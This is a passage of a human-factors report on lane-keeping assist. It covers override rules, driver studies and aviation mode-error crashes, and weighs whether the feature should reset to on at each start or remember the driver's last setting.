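Under the European Commission's rules, a driver must be able to override a steering correction with no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. If the system brakes individual wheels instead of steering, the driver must be able to override it by turning the steering wheel no more than 25 degrees. The steering support must also not drop suddenly after an override, presumably because a driver pushing hard against the motor could then turn the steering wheel too far.

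The legal limit of 50 N, applied at the rim of a steering wheel 38 cm across, amounts to a torque of 9.5 Nm. Park, Han and Lee cite earlier studies in which drivers felt overwhelmed, and had difficulty overriding the system, when its torque exceeded 3 Nm. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the legal limit covers all the force the driver must apply, not just the part needed to overcome the motor. But a system could comply with the law and still push much harder than drivers like.

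The rules also require a visual signal for every correction. If a second correction follows within three minutes and the driver does not steer during it, the car must sound a warning, and from the third correction onwards each warning must last at least ten seconds longer than the one before. This makes sense for a driver who is falling asleep, but a driver on a narrow road who puts up with the corrections could get the same lengthening warnings.

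Park and colleagues tested how the strength of lane keeping affects the driver's experience. Eighteen people aged 23 to 29 drove a simulator at about 70 km/h on a straight highway, with the maximum torque set to 1, 2 or 3 Nm and the starting point at 0, 0.4 or 0.8 m from the lane centre. They drove once to get to know each setting and once while typing on a phone.

More torque held the car steadier in its lane but disturbed the drivers more. On a scale from 0 to 100, disturbance rose from 18 at 1 Nm to 33 at 2 Nm and 51 at 3 Nm. Satisfaction was lowest at 1 Nm (27), because the weak system let the car wander. It was similar at 2 Nm (57) and 3 Nm (51). The researchers calculated an optimum of 2.3 Nm, applied once the car was 0.27 m from the centre of the lane.

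The starting point made no significant difference to disturbance, but I doubt this means that early corrections are harmless on country roads. The simulated road was straight, and the task gave drivers no reason to leave the middle of the lane, so an early correction was nearly always welcome.

### Measuring intrusion from a car's own data

The same group worked with Hyundai on real cars. Park, Kwahk and colleagues (2018) had ten expert evaluators and seven ordinary drivers drive five models on a highway with different lane-keeping settings. *Modelling the Intrusive Feelings of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* identifies four things that felt intrusive or wrong: the car left its lane, it lurched sideways, the wheel trembled, and the steering felt heavy.

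The heavy feeling is the closest to what happened at the parked van. It arises when the motor and the driver turn the wheel in opposite directions. The researchers measured this as interference torque, which equals the motor's torque when it opposes the driver's and zero when both push the same way. With a setting that drivers rated as good, interference torque typically varied by less than 0.01 Nm. With a bad one, it varied by 0.56 to 0.84 Nm, depending on how much the road curved. So even opposing torques below 1 Nm can make the steering feel bad.

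They then scored each drive by how closely its data matched those of a well-rated setting, and compared the scores with the drivers' own ratings. The scores correlated strongly with the ratings for trembling (0.92 over eight runs) and for lurching (0.88). The correlation for interference was 0.94, but this means little with only three runs.

The lane-keeping score matched drivers' ratings less closely, with a correlation of 0.62, mainly because of one run in which the car left its lane once but otherwise held it well. Drivers rated that run far lower than the data predicted, and without it the correlation rose to 0.95. One frightening moment apparently counted for more than many minutes of good lane keeping, which may also help explain why some drivers switch lane keeping off after a single bad experience.

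The researchers removed intentional lane changes from their data, so the study covers how a correction feels but not how often the software misjudges the driver. The cars were also from 2018 or earlier. The trade-off it found is probably still relevant. More torque held the lane better but made the wheel shake, while less torque felt smoother but let the car drift.

In *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems*, Deylen reports that work by ANCAP, the Australasian crash-rating programme, links a poor experience to large or rapid steering changes, strong sideways acceleration, steering that takes a lot of force to override, and corrections that send the car sideways into further danger. According to Wei (2024), professional and ordinary drivers alike gave consistent ratings when they judged a system by the movement of the wheel and the change in the car's position. Romano et al.,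 in *Impact of lane keeping assist system camera misalignment on driver behavior*, cite evidence that the car can oscillate when the driver and the system steer against each other.

Engineers can reduce this opposition. The driver's torque and the motor's torque add up at the steering column, so opposing torques cancel. In *Driver Assisted Lane Keeping with Conflict Management Using Robust Sliding Mode Controller*, Perozzi, Oudainia and colleagues (2022) designed a controller that accounts for the driver's torque when setting its own. In a driving simulator, this reduced their measure of conflict by 65% compared with the same design without that feature.

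### When the wheel turns unexpectedly

The most demanding experiments on unexpected steering come from research on emergency swerves, in which the car steers itself around an obstacle. These experiments are more than ten years old and used much higher torques than lane keeping does, but they show how people react when a steering wheel moves for no apparent reason.

*Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance*, by Hesse, Schieben and colleagues, describes three experiments at the German Aerospace Center. In each, some drivers experienced a false alarm in which the car steered sharply left although nothing was in the way. The researchers counted the driver as in control if the car moved less than 0.85 m sideways.

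| False alarm | Could the driver resist? | Drivers in control | Average maximum deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, 100 km/h, up to 9.9 Nm | Yes | 10 of 30 | 0.84 to 1.36 m, depending on the advance warning |
| Test track, 30 km/h | Yes | 15 of 15 | 0.17 m |
| Test track, 30 km/h | Not for the first 0.5 s | 0 of 15 | 1.82 m |
| Simulator, 100 km/h, about 4 Nm | Only after turning the wheel more than 22 degrees against the swerve | 0 of 42 | 1.69 to 1.97 m, depending on the advance warning |

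In the first simulator experiment, six of the ten drivers warned by two short tugs on the wheel kept control, compared with three of ten who had no warning and one of ten who heard a beep. In the last experiment, drivers took about 0.7 seconds to regain control. The researchers point out that at 100 km/h even a half-second reaction was too slow to stay within 0.85 m.

The results for real obstacles were almost the reverse. On the test track, all 15 drivers who could resist the car's steering hit the obstacle, while 14 of the 15 whose own steering the car briefly ignored avoided it. People tend to hold the wheel firmly or steer against a sudden movement, whether or not it is helping them, so the resistance that protects a driver from a false correction can also defeat a correct one. Lane keeping has a milder version of this problem, because a nudge weak enough for an attentive driver to overrule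 easily may also be too weak to help in a sharp bend.

Some drivers also brake when the car steers for them. Fricke, Griesche and colleagues tested a similar system on 40 people in a simulator (*Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention*, 2015). About half of them braked, and most reacted strongly at the wheel. An attentive driver who brakes hard because of an unwanted nudge could surprise the driver behind.

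*Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving* (2021) reports a test in which 61 people experienced false steering torques while driving a modified 2015 Jeep Cherokee on a closed track at up to 110 km/h. Whether their hands were on the wheel significantly affected how well they recovered, as did the torque's size and how quickly it built up. Someone using lane keeping assist should normally be holding the wheel, which is an advantage over the hands-free system in that study.

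The safety standard ISO 26262 classes a fault as "simply controllable" if more than 99% of average drivers can usually prevent harm, and "normally controllable" if more than 85% can, according to fka's *Safety requirements for Steer-by-Wire-Steering Systems* (2022). If leaving the lane counts as a loss of control, the swerve that only 10 of 30 drivers contained is far below both thresholds.

An ordinary lane-keeping nudge should do much better on this scale. It is weaker, and if the car has located the lane correctly, it pushes the car towards the middle of the lane. But when a driver is passing a parked van, the van may be in the middle of the lane. If the correction moves the car back at 0.3 m/s and the driver needs half a second to react, the gap to the van shrinks by about 15 cm. That is unlikely to cause a crash if the driver has left a metre, but it is frightening, and on a narrow road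 there may not be room to leave that much.

Steering against the driver is worse when it comes as a surprise. fka, a German vehicle-engineering company, planned its tests for 168 people and limited each person to two steering faults. It reasoned that after several faults, people would start to expect the next one and no longer react naturally. A driver who switched lane keeping off yesterday and believes it is still off has no reason to expect a correction either.

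## Mode errors and automation surprise in aircraft and other machines

Psychologists were studying mistaken beliefs about the state of a machine more than forty years ago, in users of text editors.

### A correct action in the wrong situation

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) sorted about 1,000 reports of slips, or unintended actions, by where the error arose. In one example, Norman meant to drive to the fish store, but the route was nearly the same as his way home, so the stronger habit took over and he ended up at home without any fish.

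A mode error begins when a person misjudges the situation, even if they then carry out the action perfectly. Many text editors of the time had one mode for typing text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a user who typed the word "edit" in command mode, meaning to add it to the text, deleted the whole manuscript and then lost the ability to undo the deletion.

People can also misread a machine in this way. Norman mentions autopilots and digital watches, whose displays mean different things in different modes.

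Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives a household example. Someone presses the power button on a universal remote to turn on the DVD player, but the remote is in TV mode, so the television turns off. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, explains that this error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that treats the same input differently in different modes.

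Norman argued that people notice a slip only when they can see that what happened differs from what they intended. Mode errors are hard to catch because the user pressed the button they meant to press, so nothing seems wrong until the machine responds.

### Machines that change mode without a command

Early text editors changed mode only when the user told them to. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a 1993 report for NASA, Sarter and Woods argued that the idea of mode error had to be widened for aircraft, because an autopilot can also change mode by itself. It may do so when the aircraft reaches an altitude the crew entered earlier, or to keep the aircraft within safe limits. On the Boeing 737-300, for example, if the pilot selects too steep a rate of climb, the system switches to a different climb mode to maintain a safe airspeed.

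A mode error in a text editor does harm only when the user types something, but the pilot of an automated aircraft can get into trouble by doing nothing, if the autopilot has changed mode and the pilot needs to step in. In a 1995 paper, Sarter and Woods therefore emphasized mode awareness, which includes anticipating what the automation will do next as well as knowing what it is doing now.

Sarter and Woods credit Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, with identifying the three questions pilots most often ask about it: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? They added a fourth, about how the aircraft got into its current mode. A display that shows only the current mode does not give pilots this information.

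In 1997, Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings wrote about "automation surprises", in which the automation does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they expected. A surprise often reveals a mode error, but a crew can also be surprised without having made any wrong input.

A command can also have a side effect that the pilot does not intend. Sarter and Woods give the example of an airliner that crashed at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had a descent mode in which the engines went to idle and the autopilot ignored any altitude limits the crew had programmed. One of at least three ways to activate this mode was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected one. The pilot did this, apparently without realising how close the aircraft was to that altitude, and so had no reason to check for a mode change. The crew discovered the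 change ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to prevent the crash.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods tested mode awareness in 20 airline pilots, who each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, and an observer introduced faults. The pilots also answered questions about what the automation was doing and what they expected it to do.

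Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. The unusual situations were much harder:

- **Abandoning a take-off at 40 knots.** At this speed the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left this step out when they described what they would do. Three of them remembered it when asked directly. Of the four who included it, one was following what he took to be standard procedure and did not know the reason for it.
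- **Climbing too steeply.** Eleven pilots, including all six trainees, could not say what would happen if they selected an excessive rate of climb.
- **Predicting a new option.** Only five knew the height at which the mode for breaking off a landing becomes available.
- **Losing the guidance signal.** During the final descent, the observer switched off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, and the matching symbols disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at it. Sarter and Woods did not time the delays precisely, but concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to signal a problem.

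Experience helped with some tasks. After entering a new target, such as an altitude, five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate a mode that would achieve it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But even experienced pilots had gaps in their knowledge they were unaware of, and one comment after the flight was "I never knew that I did not know this."

The researchers designed the flight to expose such errors, so these figures do not measure how often pilots make them in service. Still, the results show that people can use a system competently for hundreds of hours without understanding when it changes mode, since the pilots with service experience averaged about 1,000 hours in cockpits of this type.

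### The crash near Strasbourg

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The captain had briefed a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot's control panel used one knob and one display window for both the angle and the rate of descent, and a button switched between the two. According to *Airbus A320-111*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the crash, an angle of 3.3 degrees would have appeared as "-3.3". In the rate-of-descent mode, "-33" meant 3,300 feet per minute.

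The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) established that the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800, and that the crew did not correct it. The Commission could not establish why, so the mode error that made this crash famous is a likely explanation but not a proven one. It considered two explanations "quite probable": confusion about the mode, which the crew either forgot to change or did not change properly, or a mistake in entering the number. It considered a fault in the control panel very improbable but could not rule one out. The aircraft's recorders had not stored what the pilots entered on the panel or what their screens showed.

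The commission's analysis of the displays holds whichever explanation is right, because the crew had about a minute to notice the descent. The panel showed which mode was active, but in letters much smaller than the numbers and readable only from directly in front. The main flight display also named the mode and drew a box around it for ten seconds after any change, but a pilot had to look within about two degrees of the name to read it. If the crew had forgotten to change modes, there would have been no change for the box to highlight, and they would have had to notice its absence.

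Other indications were no more effective. The main display did not repeat the selected rate or angle, so the crew could not check their entry there. The guidance bars were centred because the aircraft was doing what the autopilot had been set to do, and pilots read centred bars as a sign that all is well. The commission estimated that the vertical speed indicator showed an amber warning for about the last 40 seconds. The captain extended the airbrakes 28 seconds before impact, so he had probably looked at the speed reading on the same display, but he did not react to the rate of descent.

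The commission concluded that the displays worked well for a crew that knew its flight path but gave too little warning to one that was mistaken about it. It also blamed the pilots' limited experience of the A320 (162 and 61 hours), their poor communication, a sudden increase in their workload, and the lack of a system to warn them that they were close to the ground.

Airbus later changed its designs to show a rate of descent with four digits, as "-3300". Flight International reported that a court acquitted Airbus's former chief engineer of charges relating to the aircraft's design.

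### A battery change in Afghanistan

On 5 December 2001, an American B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on American soldiers and their Afghan allies north of Kandahar. Hamid Karzai, who became Afghanistan's interim leader that day, was among the injured. *Two U.S. Troops Die in 2nd 'Friendly Fire' Accident* (Rhem, 2001), the Pentagon's first account, gave no cause.

*'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (Loeb, Washington Post, March 2002) reported, citing a single unnamed senior defence official, that an air controller on the ground had changed the battery in the GPS device he was using to target a Taliban position. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*, the device automatically displayed its own location after a battery change. The controller did not re-enter the target's coordinates, and radioed his own position to the aircraft.

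This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than its frequent retelling suggests. Like the Post, the Los Angeles Times relied on unnamed defence officials, possibly including the Post's source. The military was still investigating at the time. Dawn's *Karzai lucky to be alive* (2002) summarises the Post's report, so it is not independent confirmation. All three newspapers report that three American soldiers died, but Dawn reports five Afghan deaths and the Los Angeles Times about 25.

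If the account is right, the controller mistook his own coordinates on the display for the target's, which is the kind of misreading Norman described for watches and autopilots.

### Why a silent return to a default is different

In each of these cases, someone may have been wrong about a machine's state, but the machines got into those states in different ways.

| How the mismatch arises | Example | What the person remembers |
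|---|---|---|
| The person does not make a change they intended | Strasbourg, if the crew forgot to change mode | The intention, perhaps mistaken for the action |
| A command has a side effect | Bangalore | The command, but not its side effect |
| The automation reaches a target or limit | A climb that is too steep in a 737-300 | The mode they selected, which was correct at the time |
| A restart restores a default | The GPS device, as reported | The setting they entered, which was correct at the time |

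A person who forgot to press a button might catch the mistake by thinking back over what they did. This does not help after a restart, because the controller could correctly remember entering the target's coordinates, and a clearer memory would have given him less reason to check them.

An attentive pilot can see an autopilot change mode in flight because its displays are on. But a device that loses a setting while it has no power can't display the change, and is already in a different state when the screen comes back on. The cause is also easy to overlook, because people change a battery to restore power, not to alter a setting.

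The restored state can also look normal. The controller's own position looked like any other set of coordinates, and it was close enough to the target's to seem credible. A blank screen would have forced him to enter the target's coordinates again.

### Making the mode harder to miss

The most direct remedy is to have fewer modes. Aviation Today reports that some people, including pilots, have thrown away their universal remotes and gone back to a separate one for each machine. Sarter and Woods recommend reducing the number and complexity of modes, but acknowledge that customers want different functions and that no single way of flying suits every situation.

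Where modes are necessary, designers can make them easier to tell apart, as the extra zeros on the A320's panel do. They can also announce each change, as the ten-second box on the A320's display did, but a pilot concentrating on something else could miss the box. Sarter and Woods suggest using sound or touch, since pilots' eyes are often busy. They cite work by Andrew Monk (1986) on sound and by Abigail Sellen, Gordon Kurtenbach and William Buxton (1992) on feedback that the user can feel.

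A computer keyboard shows why it can help to make the user hold a mode on physically. Caps Lock stays on after the user lets go, and people often notice only when they see a line of capitals. Shift works only while a finger holds it down, so the user can feel that it is on. Holding down a key suits a mode that lasts a few seconds, but it is impractical for one that has to last a whole flight.

Sarter and Woods also discuss machines that block actions unsuited to the current mode. To do this reliably, the machine would have to detect what the user intends; otherwise it would interrupt sensible actions. Alternatively, the automation could change mode only with the crew's agreement. That would prevent silent changes, but approving every one would add to the workload that automation is supposed to reduce.

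Training also has limits. Three of the 16 pilots who forgot to disconnect the automatic throttle could explain afterwards how it worked, but had not applied that knowledge when they needed it.

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its human-factors design standard, requires an automated system to keep the user informed of its operating mode. It also requires a warning if the user manually selects a potentially unsafe mode. This warning requirement would not cover an unsafe mode that the machine enters by itself, so the user would then depend on the system's general requirement to show its mode.

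### Starting in a known, safe state

When a machine always starts in the same state, the user has to learn only that state and does not need to know what happened the last time someone used it. This advantage matters most when several people share the machine. Sarter and Woods note that automation is harder to keep track of when another person can change its settings without the user's agreement. If a machine remembers its settings, the next user inherits choices they did not make and may not know about.

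Starting in the same state every time also limits how long a forgotten choice can do harm, which was part of the case for resetting stability control. Old information can be dangerous after a loss of power. A GPS device that showed its last stored position as current could mislead someone who had since moved several kilometres.

But the principle assumes that the user knows the machine has restarted, knows which state it starts in, and has the time and attention to change that state before it matters. The air controller must have known about the restart, since he had changed the battery himself. But he apparently either did not know what the restart had done to the coordinates or did not think of it under pressure.

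It also assumes that the designer can choose a state that is safe for whatever the user does next. Starting a GPS device on its own position makes sense if the user is lost, but not if they are about to direct an air strike. Airline crews have checklists that prompt them to check their settings before take-off, whereas a driver can start the car and pull away without checking anything.

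## What the reset does to a driver's knowledge of the car

A driver who knows whether lane keeping is on knows whether to expect a tug near the centre line. Problems arise when a driver is wrong about the setting.

| | The driver believes it is on | The driver believes it is off |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping is on | A correction is no great surprise | Unexpected steering |
| Lane keeping is off | Missing protection | The driver knows there is no backup |

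"Believes" here means what the driver acts on. A driver who knows that the car resets, but is thinking about a meeting when they pull away, may be as startled by a steering correction as someone who never knew.

### Starts, button presses and changes of driver

The three starting policies lead to different mistakes.

| Event | Reset-to-on | Reset-to-off | Remembered setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same driver starts the car again | Unexpected steering, if the driver switched it off last time and relies on that | Missing protection, if the driver switched it on last time and relies on that | No mismatch, if the driver remembers the last setting |
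| The driver presses the button after starting | Switches it off | Switches it on | Depends on the stored setting |
| Someone else takes the car | Unexpected steering, if they think it is off | Missing protection, if they think it is on | Either mistake, depending on what the last driver chose |

A remembered setting works best when the same person drives every day, because the driver's last choice still applies. If lane keeping switches back on at every start, a driver who correctly remembers switching it off on Monday will wrongly expect it to be off on Tuesday.

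Pressing a button out of habit works better with a setting that resets, because the press always has the same result. A driver who moves from a car that resets lane keeping to one that remembers the setting may keep holding the button down at every start, and so switch lane keeping off one day and on the next.

A remembered setting can also mislead a driver who never shares the car. If someone who likes lane keeping switches it off for roadworks and forgets to switch it back on, it can stay off for weeks instead of coming back on at the next start, because the absence of lane corrections is hard to notice.

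### A count over 1,000 starts

A rough count shows how often each mistake might happen. All the rates in it are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose an owner always wants lane keeping off, but the car turns it back on at every start. If the owner forgets to press the button on 10% of starts and nobody else drives the car, lane keeping could surprise them on 100 of every 1,000 trips. If the car remembered the setting, there would be no such trips.

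Now suppose that other people take 5% of the 1,000 trips, and that half of them expect lane keeping to be on. If the car remembers the owner's "off" setting, 25 trips go without protection that the driver expects. If the car resets to "on", those drivers get what they expect, but on the other 25 trips the driver may feel unexpected steering. The owner also forgets to switch lane keeping off on 95 of the other 950 starts, which makes 120 possible surprises in total.

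For a forgetting rate *f*, a share of trips by other drivers *s*, and a share of those drivers who expect protection *e*, the sums are:

*possible surprises under reset-to-on = 1,000 × [f(1 − s) + s(1 − e)]*

*trips missing expected protection with a remembered setting = 1,000 × s × e*

They assume that the other drivers leave the setting alone. Different inputs can reverse the ranking:

| Assumptions | Reset-to-on: possible unexpected steering | Remembered setting: missing expected protection |
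|---|---|---|
| Owner wants it off and forgets on 10% of starts; others take 5% of trips; half of them expect protection | 120 | 25 |
| Owner forgets on only 2% of starts; others take 5% of trips; 90% expect protection | 24 | 45 |
| Owner forgets on 10% of starts; others take 30% of trips; 90% expect protection | 100 | 270 |
| Sole driver wants it on, but ten times forgets to restore it after roadworks and takes 15 more trips to notice | 0 | 150 |

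Changing only *f*, *s* or *e* from its value in the first row never makes the reset the better option. Even if the owner never forgets, the two columns are only equal, at 25 each. But if 90% of the other drivers expect protection, the reset becomes better once the owner forgets on fewer than about 4% of starts, or once other people take more than about 11% of the trips.

In a car with one regular driver who dislikes lane keeping, a remembered setting therefore leads to fewer mistaken beliefs about whether the feature is on. The reset leads to fewer in a shared car whose drivers mostly expect lane keeping to be on, and for a driver who likes the feature but sometimes switches it off. This count leaves out the many trips on which the owner knowingly drives without lane keeping, which matter for safety but involve no mistaken belief.

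### Forgetting the feature and not knowing about it

Two readers' letters illustrate how drivers can be surprised by the same thing for different reasons. They are anecdotes, so they don't show how common either case is.

In *Can I permanently disable lane keep assist?* (2025), Ross answered a Kia Sportage owner who had written to the British motoring site Honest John. The owner finds it a pain to switch lane keep assist off on every journey and sometimes forgets, and then notices only "when the car starts pulling you over". On one narrow country lane, the car pulled towards the verge and hit a pothole, which damaged a tyre. It is unclear from the letter whether the owner had forgotten to switch the feature off that day.

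According to the owner, the car lets the driver switch lane keeping off only above 40 mph. If so, the driver can't press the button as part of a routine before pulling away, and has to remember it later, when they need to watch the road.

*Why are lanekeeping safety systems always switched on?* (The Daily Telegraph, 2022) describes a reader who hired a Toyota Yaris on holiday and thought the steering was faulty, because the car pulled across the road as though the brakes were binding. The cause was the car's lane-keeping system.

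The Kia owner's problem is a slip that the reset makes possible and a remembered setting would have prevented. The hirer did not know the feature existed, and a remembered setting could have surprised them in the same way if the previous hirer had left lane keeping on.

Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, draw on earlier work that separates knowing which modes a car has from knowing which one is active. The hirer did not know which modes the car had, while the Kia owner knew them but sometimes lost track of which one was active. A driver can learn the modes once, from a manual or a salesperson, but has to keep track of the active one on every trip.

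Many owners do not even know that their car has lane keeping. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 US owners of cars from model year 2021 or later. Lane keeping was standard on all these models, according to a Consumer Reports catalogue, yet 29.4% of the owners said their car did not have it. Only 17.1% made this mistake about adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. Even so, slightly more owners were very or fully confident of their answer about lane keeping (77.5%) than about cruise control (73.4%).

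About 61% of owners of a 2021 model were right about lane keeping, compared with over 90% of owners of a 2025 model. Owners who were both right and confident most often gave having used the feature as their reason. Among owners who were unsure, those who were wrong were more likely than those who were right to say that they had never tried it or had received no information about it.

The researchers did not check individual cars, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the catalogue. They also could not detect the opposite mistake, in which owners believe their car has lane keeping when it does not. Such drivers would lack protection they expect, whatever the starting policy.

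An owner who doesn't know that lane keeping exists won't have switched it off on purpose. If the feature was on from the factory, a remembered setting would normally leave it on, and the first correction would be as puzzling as it would be under a reset. Two-thirds of the owners in the survey also used other vehicles, such as shared or rental cars, at least occasionally, so even a well-informed owner may sometimes be in the same position as someone hiring a car.

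### Icons, messages and the feel of the wheel

Carsten and Martens (2018) say in *How can humans understand their automated cars?* that a driver should be able to tell with one short glance whether a system is on. Their paper reviews design principles and the displays of cars then on sale, mainly for lane centring. In a Volvo S90 and a Mercedes E-Class, a steering-wheel symbol turned from green to grey when the steering help was on but not working properly. They thought that, without a sound, drivers would notice this change only by chance or by constantly checking the display instead of the road.

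A reset on a car like the Kia Tasman is even harder to notice, because the icon changes colour while the car is off and the driver never sees it happen.

Symbols also vary between brands. A 2020 summer-school presentation for L3Pilot, a European research project on automated driving, included a chart of the driver-assistance symbols then in use, with a separate column for each manufacturer. A driver who knows the symbols in their own car may misread those in a hired one.

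A message on the screen at start-up could tell the driver about the reset before lane keeping makes its first correction. A car that records the last setting but still resets could display "lane keeping is on again" only after a trip on which the driver had switched the feature off. In a car that restores the last setting, the useful message would be that lane keeping is still off. Either message would appear while the driver was also dealing with seat belts, mirrors, navigation and other alerts, and drivers would probably soon stop noticing one that appeared at every start.

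The feel of the wheel is harder to ignore, but it comes late and the driver may not recognise it. The hirer felt the Yaris pull and suspected a fault. Drivers still seem to rely on the car's movements. *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) cites a 2020 road study by Wilson and colleagues in which drivers often discovered that cruise control had switched on or off from the car's speed rather than the display. Some missed an accidental switch-off despite a sound and a visual signal.

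### A lane symbol can be wrong about the lane

The icon may show the driver that lane keeping is on, but not reliably whether the system can detect the lane. When the markings were hard to perceive, the dashboards that Yang and colleagues studied showed the lane as "not detected" only 47% of the time. The figure was 79% for Honda, 46% for Toyota and Lexus, and 44% for Hyundai. This is not a fair ranking of brands, because Honda's result comes from a single model and the cars drove on different roads, but Honda's result does suggest that more complete reporting is possible.

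The dashboards also gave many false alarms. Only 30% of "not detected" reports came during seconds when the markings were hard to perceive, and the share would probably be lower in ordinary driving, because the researchers chose recordings with difficult conditions. A car's model alone predicted what its display showed almost as well as the model combined with the markings, light, traffic and speed. A driver who sees the lane symbol come and go for no visible reason has little reason to keep looking at it.

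Yang and colleagues then looked at "silent" seconds, in which the dashboard showed a detected lane while a separate camera system had low confidence in it. They found 216 of these per hour of driving. The driver was steering firmly in 78% of them, mostly through sharp turns at low speed, so the dashboard's failure to show the low confidence probably did little harm.

In the other 22%, or about 48 seconds per hour, the force on the wheel was low enough to suggest that the driver was leaving the steering to the car. The researchers compared these silent seconds with others in which the driver also steered lightly but the dashboard and the camera both indicated that the lane was visible. After they adjusted for speed, bends and car model, the car's position in its lane varied about 60% more in the three seconds after a silent second than after the others. The car moved sideways by more than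 half a metre in 46% of the silent cases, compared with 6% of the others.

Part of this difference may be measurement error, because the car's position came from the same camera system, whose readings are noisier when its confidence is low. But the difference was about as large on clear markings and in daylight, where the readings are most reliable.

These results complicate the argument that the reset keeps drivers correctly informed. The reset turns the feature on at every start, but a driver who relies on it can still be without help. In these recordings, the silent seconds with light steering made up about 1.3% of driving time. In the first version of the count above, a remembered setting left drivers without the protection they expected on 2.5% of trips. The two figures measure different things, and the second rests on invented inputs, but they suggest that the starting setting is only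 one source of misplaced confidence.

### What studies of drivers have found

Most research on mode awareness in cars concerns lane centring and the handover of control between driver and car. None of the driver studies described here tested a reset, and a published experiment that compares starting policies is hard to find. Researchers could run a simple one by lending drivers the same car model with different starting policies for a few weeks and asking them at random moments whether lane keeping was on.

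Kim and colleagues come closest to testing what drivers expect a system to return to. In 2022, 16 people drove a modified Volvo XC90 on a public highway in Gothenburg for about 45 minutes. They could drive manually, supervise a combination of cruise control and steering help, or, on some stretches, hand over the driving completely. In this last mode, the participants believed the car was driving itself, but a researcher hidden in the back seat was driving.

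After full automation ended, the car always returned to manual driving. Three people were unsure which mode they were in, and two of them had expected the car to return to the supervised assistance they had been using. Those two were like a driver who switches lane keeping off and expects it to stay off.

Two people are very little evidence, and Kim and colleagues also cite a survey in which drivers preferred to return to manual driving after such a handover. They recommend that the car always return to the same mode, so that drivers can learn what to expect. This is a good argument for some kind of reset, but it doesn't settle whether the system should start on or off. All three cases of confusion came at the driver's first handover, which fits the idea that people learn a consistent rule quickly. But learning the rule would not help the Kia owner much, because the owner already knows it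 and forgets to act on it.

The study also found mismatches while the car was moving. Three drivers accidentally switched off the supervised assistance with a pedal, six times in all. They noticed after a while but did not understand why. Five took their hands off the wheel in the supervised mode, which did not allow it, and three kept their hands on when they did not have to. Novakazi (2025) describes a mistake closer to the reset surprise, in which drivers believed a level of automation was off when it was on.

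A driver whose hands are in the wrong place has not necessarily confused the modes. Plum and Shi point out that someone who texts while supervising the car may wrongly think it is driving itself, or may know the rules and ignore them. A driver who has lost track of the mode can also do the right thing by luck. Plum and Shi know of no standard way to measure awareness of driving modes, so counts from different studies are hard to compare.

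For *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) ran a larger survey in 2021 of 604 American owners who regularly used lane centring. Among them, 48% of those with Tesla's Autopilot, 25% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise and 23% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist said that their car had at some point done something unexpected that forced them to intervene. These figures cover the whole time that people had owned their cars, so they don't give a rate per trip. The question covered failures of the system as well as mistakes about its mode.

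When the driver steers within the lane, Super Cruise pauses its steering and resumes once the driver stops steering, but Autopilot's steering switches off completely. A driver used to Autopilot could be surprised when Super Cruise starts steering again, and one used to Super Cruise could wait for Autopilot to resume when it won't. Seven people in the survey mistook a pause or switch-off caused by their own steering or pedal use for a penalty that locks inattentive drivers out of the system.

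### How serious each mistake is

An automation surprise can be an action the driver didn't expect or the absence of one the driver did expect. Carsten and Martens argue that designers must always avoid unexpected actions because of the safety risk. Their examples of missing actions are mild, such as a car that does not pull away when the one in front does, but a missing lane correction can be much worse.

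An attentive driver can at least tell from an unexpected correction that they were wrong about the setting. They can usually overrule it with a little force and then switch the feature off. The harm is mostly irritation or fright, though it can be worse, as with the Kia owner's tyre, and could be much worse on a narrow road with a cyclist alongside. A driver who wrongly believes that lane keeping is on gets no such sign, and may make hundreds of trips before finding out as the car leaves the road.

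Most trips with a mistaken belief end without a surprise or a missed correction. Suppose that an unwanted correction happens on one trip in ten, and a drift that lane keeping would have corrected happens on one trip in a thousand. The 120 trips with a possible surprise in the earlier count then produce 12 surprises per 1,000 starts, and the 25 trips without expected protection produce one missed correction per 40,000 starts. On these assumptions, a missed correction would have to be 480 times as harmful as a surprise for the two policies to do equal harm through mistaken beliefs. That ratio is plausible, because most surprises cause a moment's annoyance and some departures from the road kill people.

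A mistaken belief that lane keeping is on does extra harm if it makes the driver less careful. Drivers do behave differently with lane centring on. In the survey by Mueller and colleagues, 49% of Super Cruise users said they texted at least sometimes with the system on, compared with 14% with it off. The figures were 44% and 18% for Autopilot, and 19% and 10% for ProPILOT Assist.

Lane keeping assist does nothing until the car nears a line, so it gives drivers much less reason to relax. Most of them probably steer the same way whether they think it is on or off. If the car keeps the feature off from an earlier drive, the danger for these drivers is that it won't correct them when they drift. Knowing it is off would help mainly by prompting them to switch it on.

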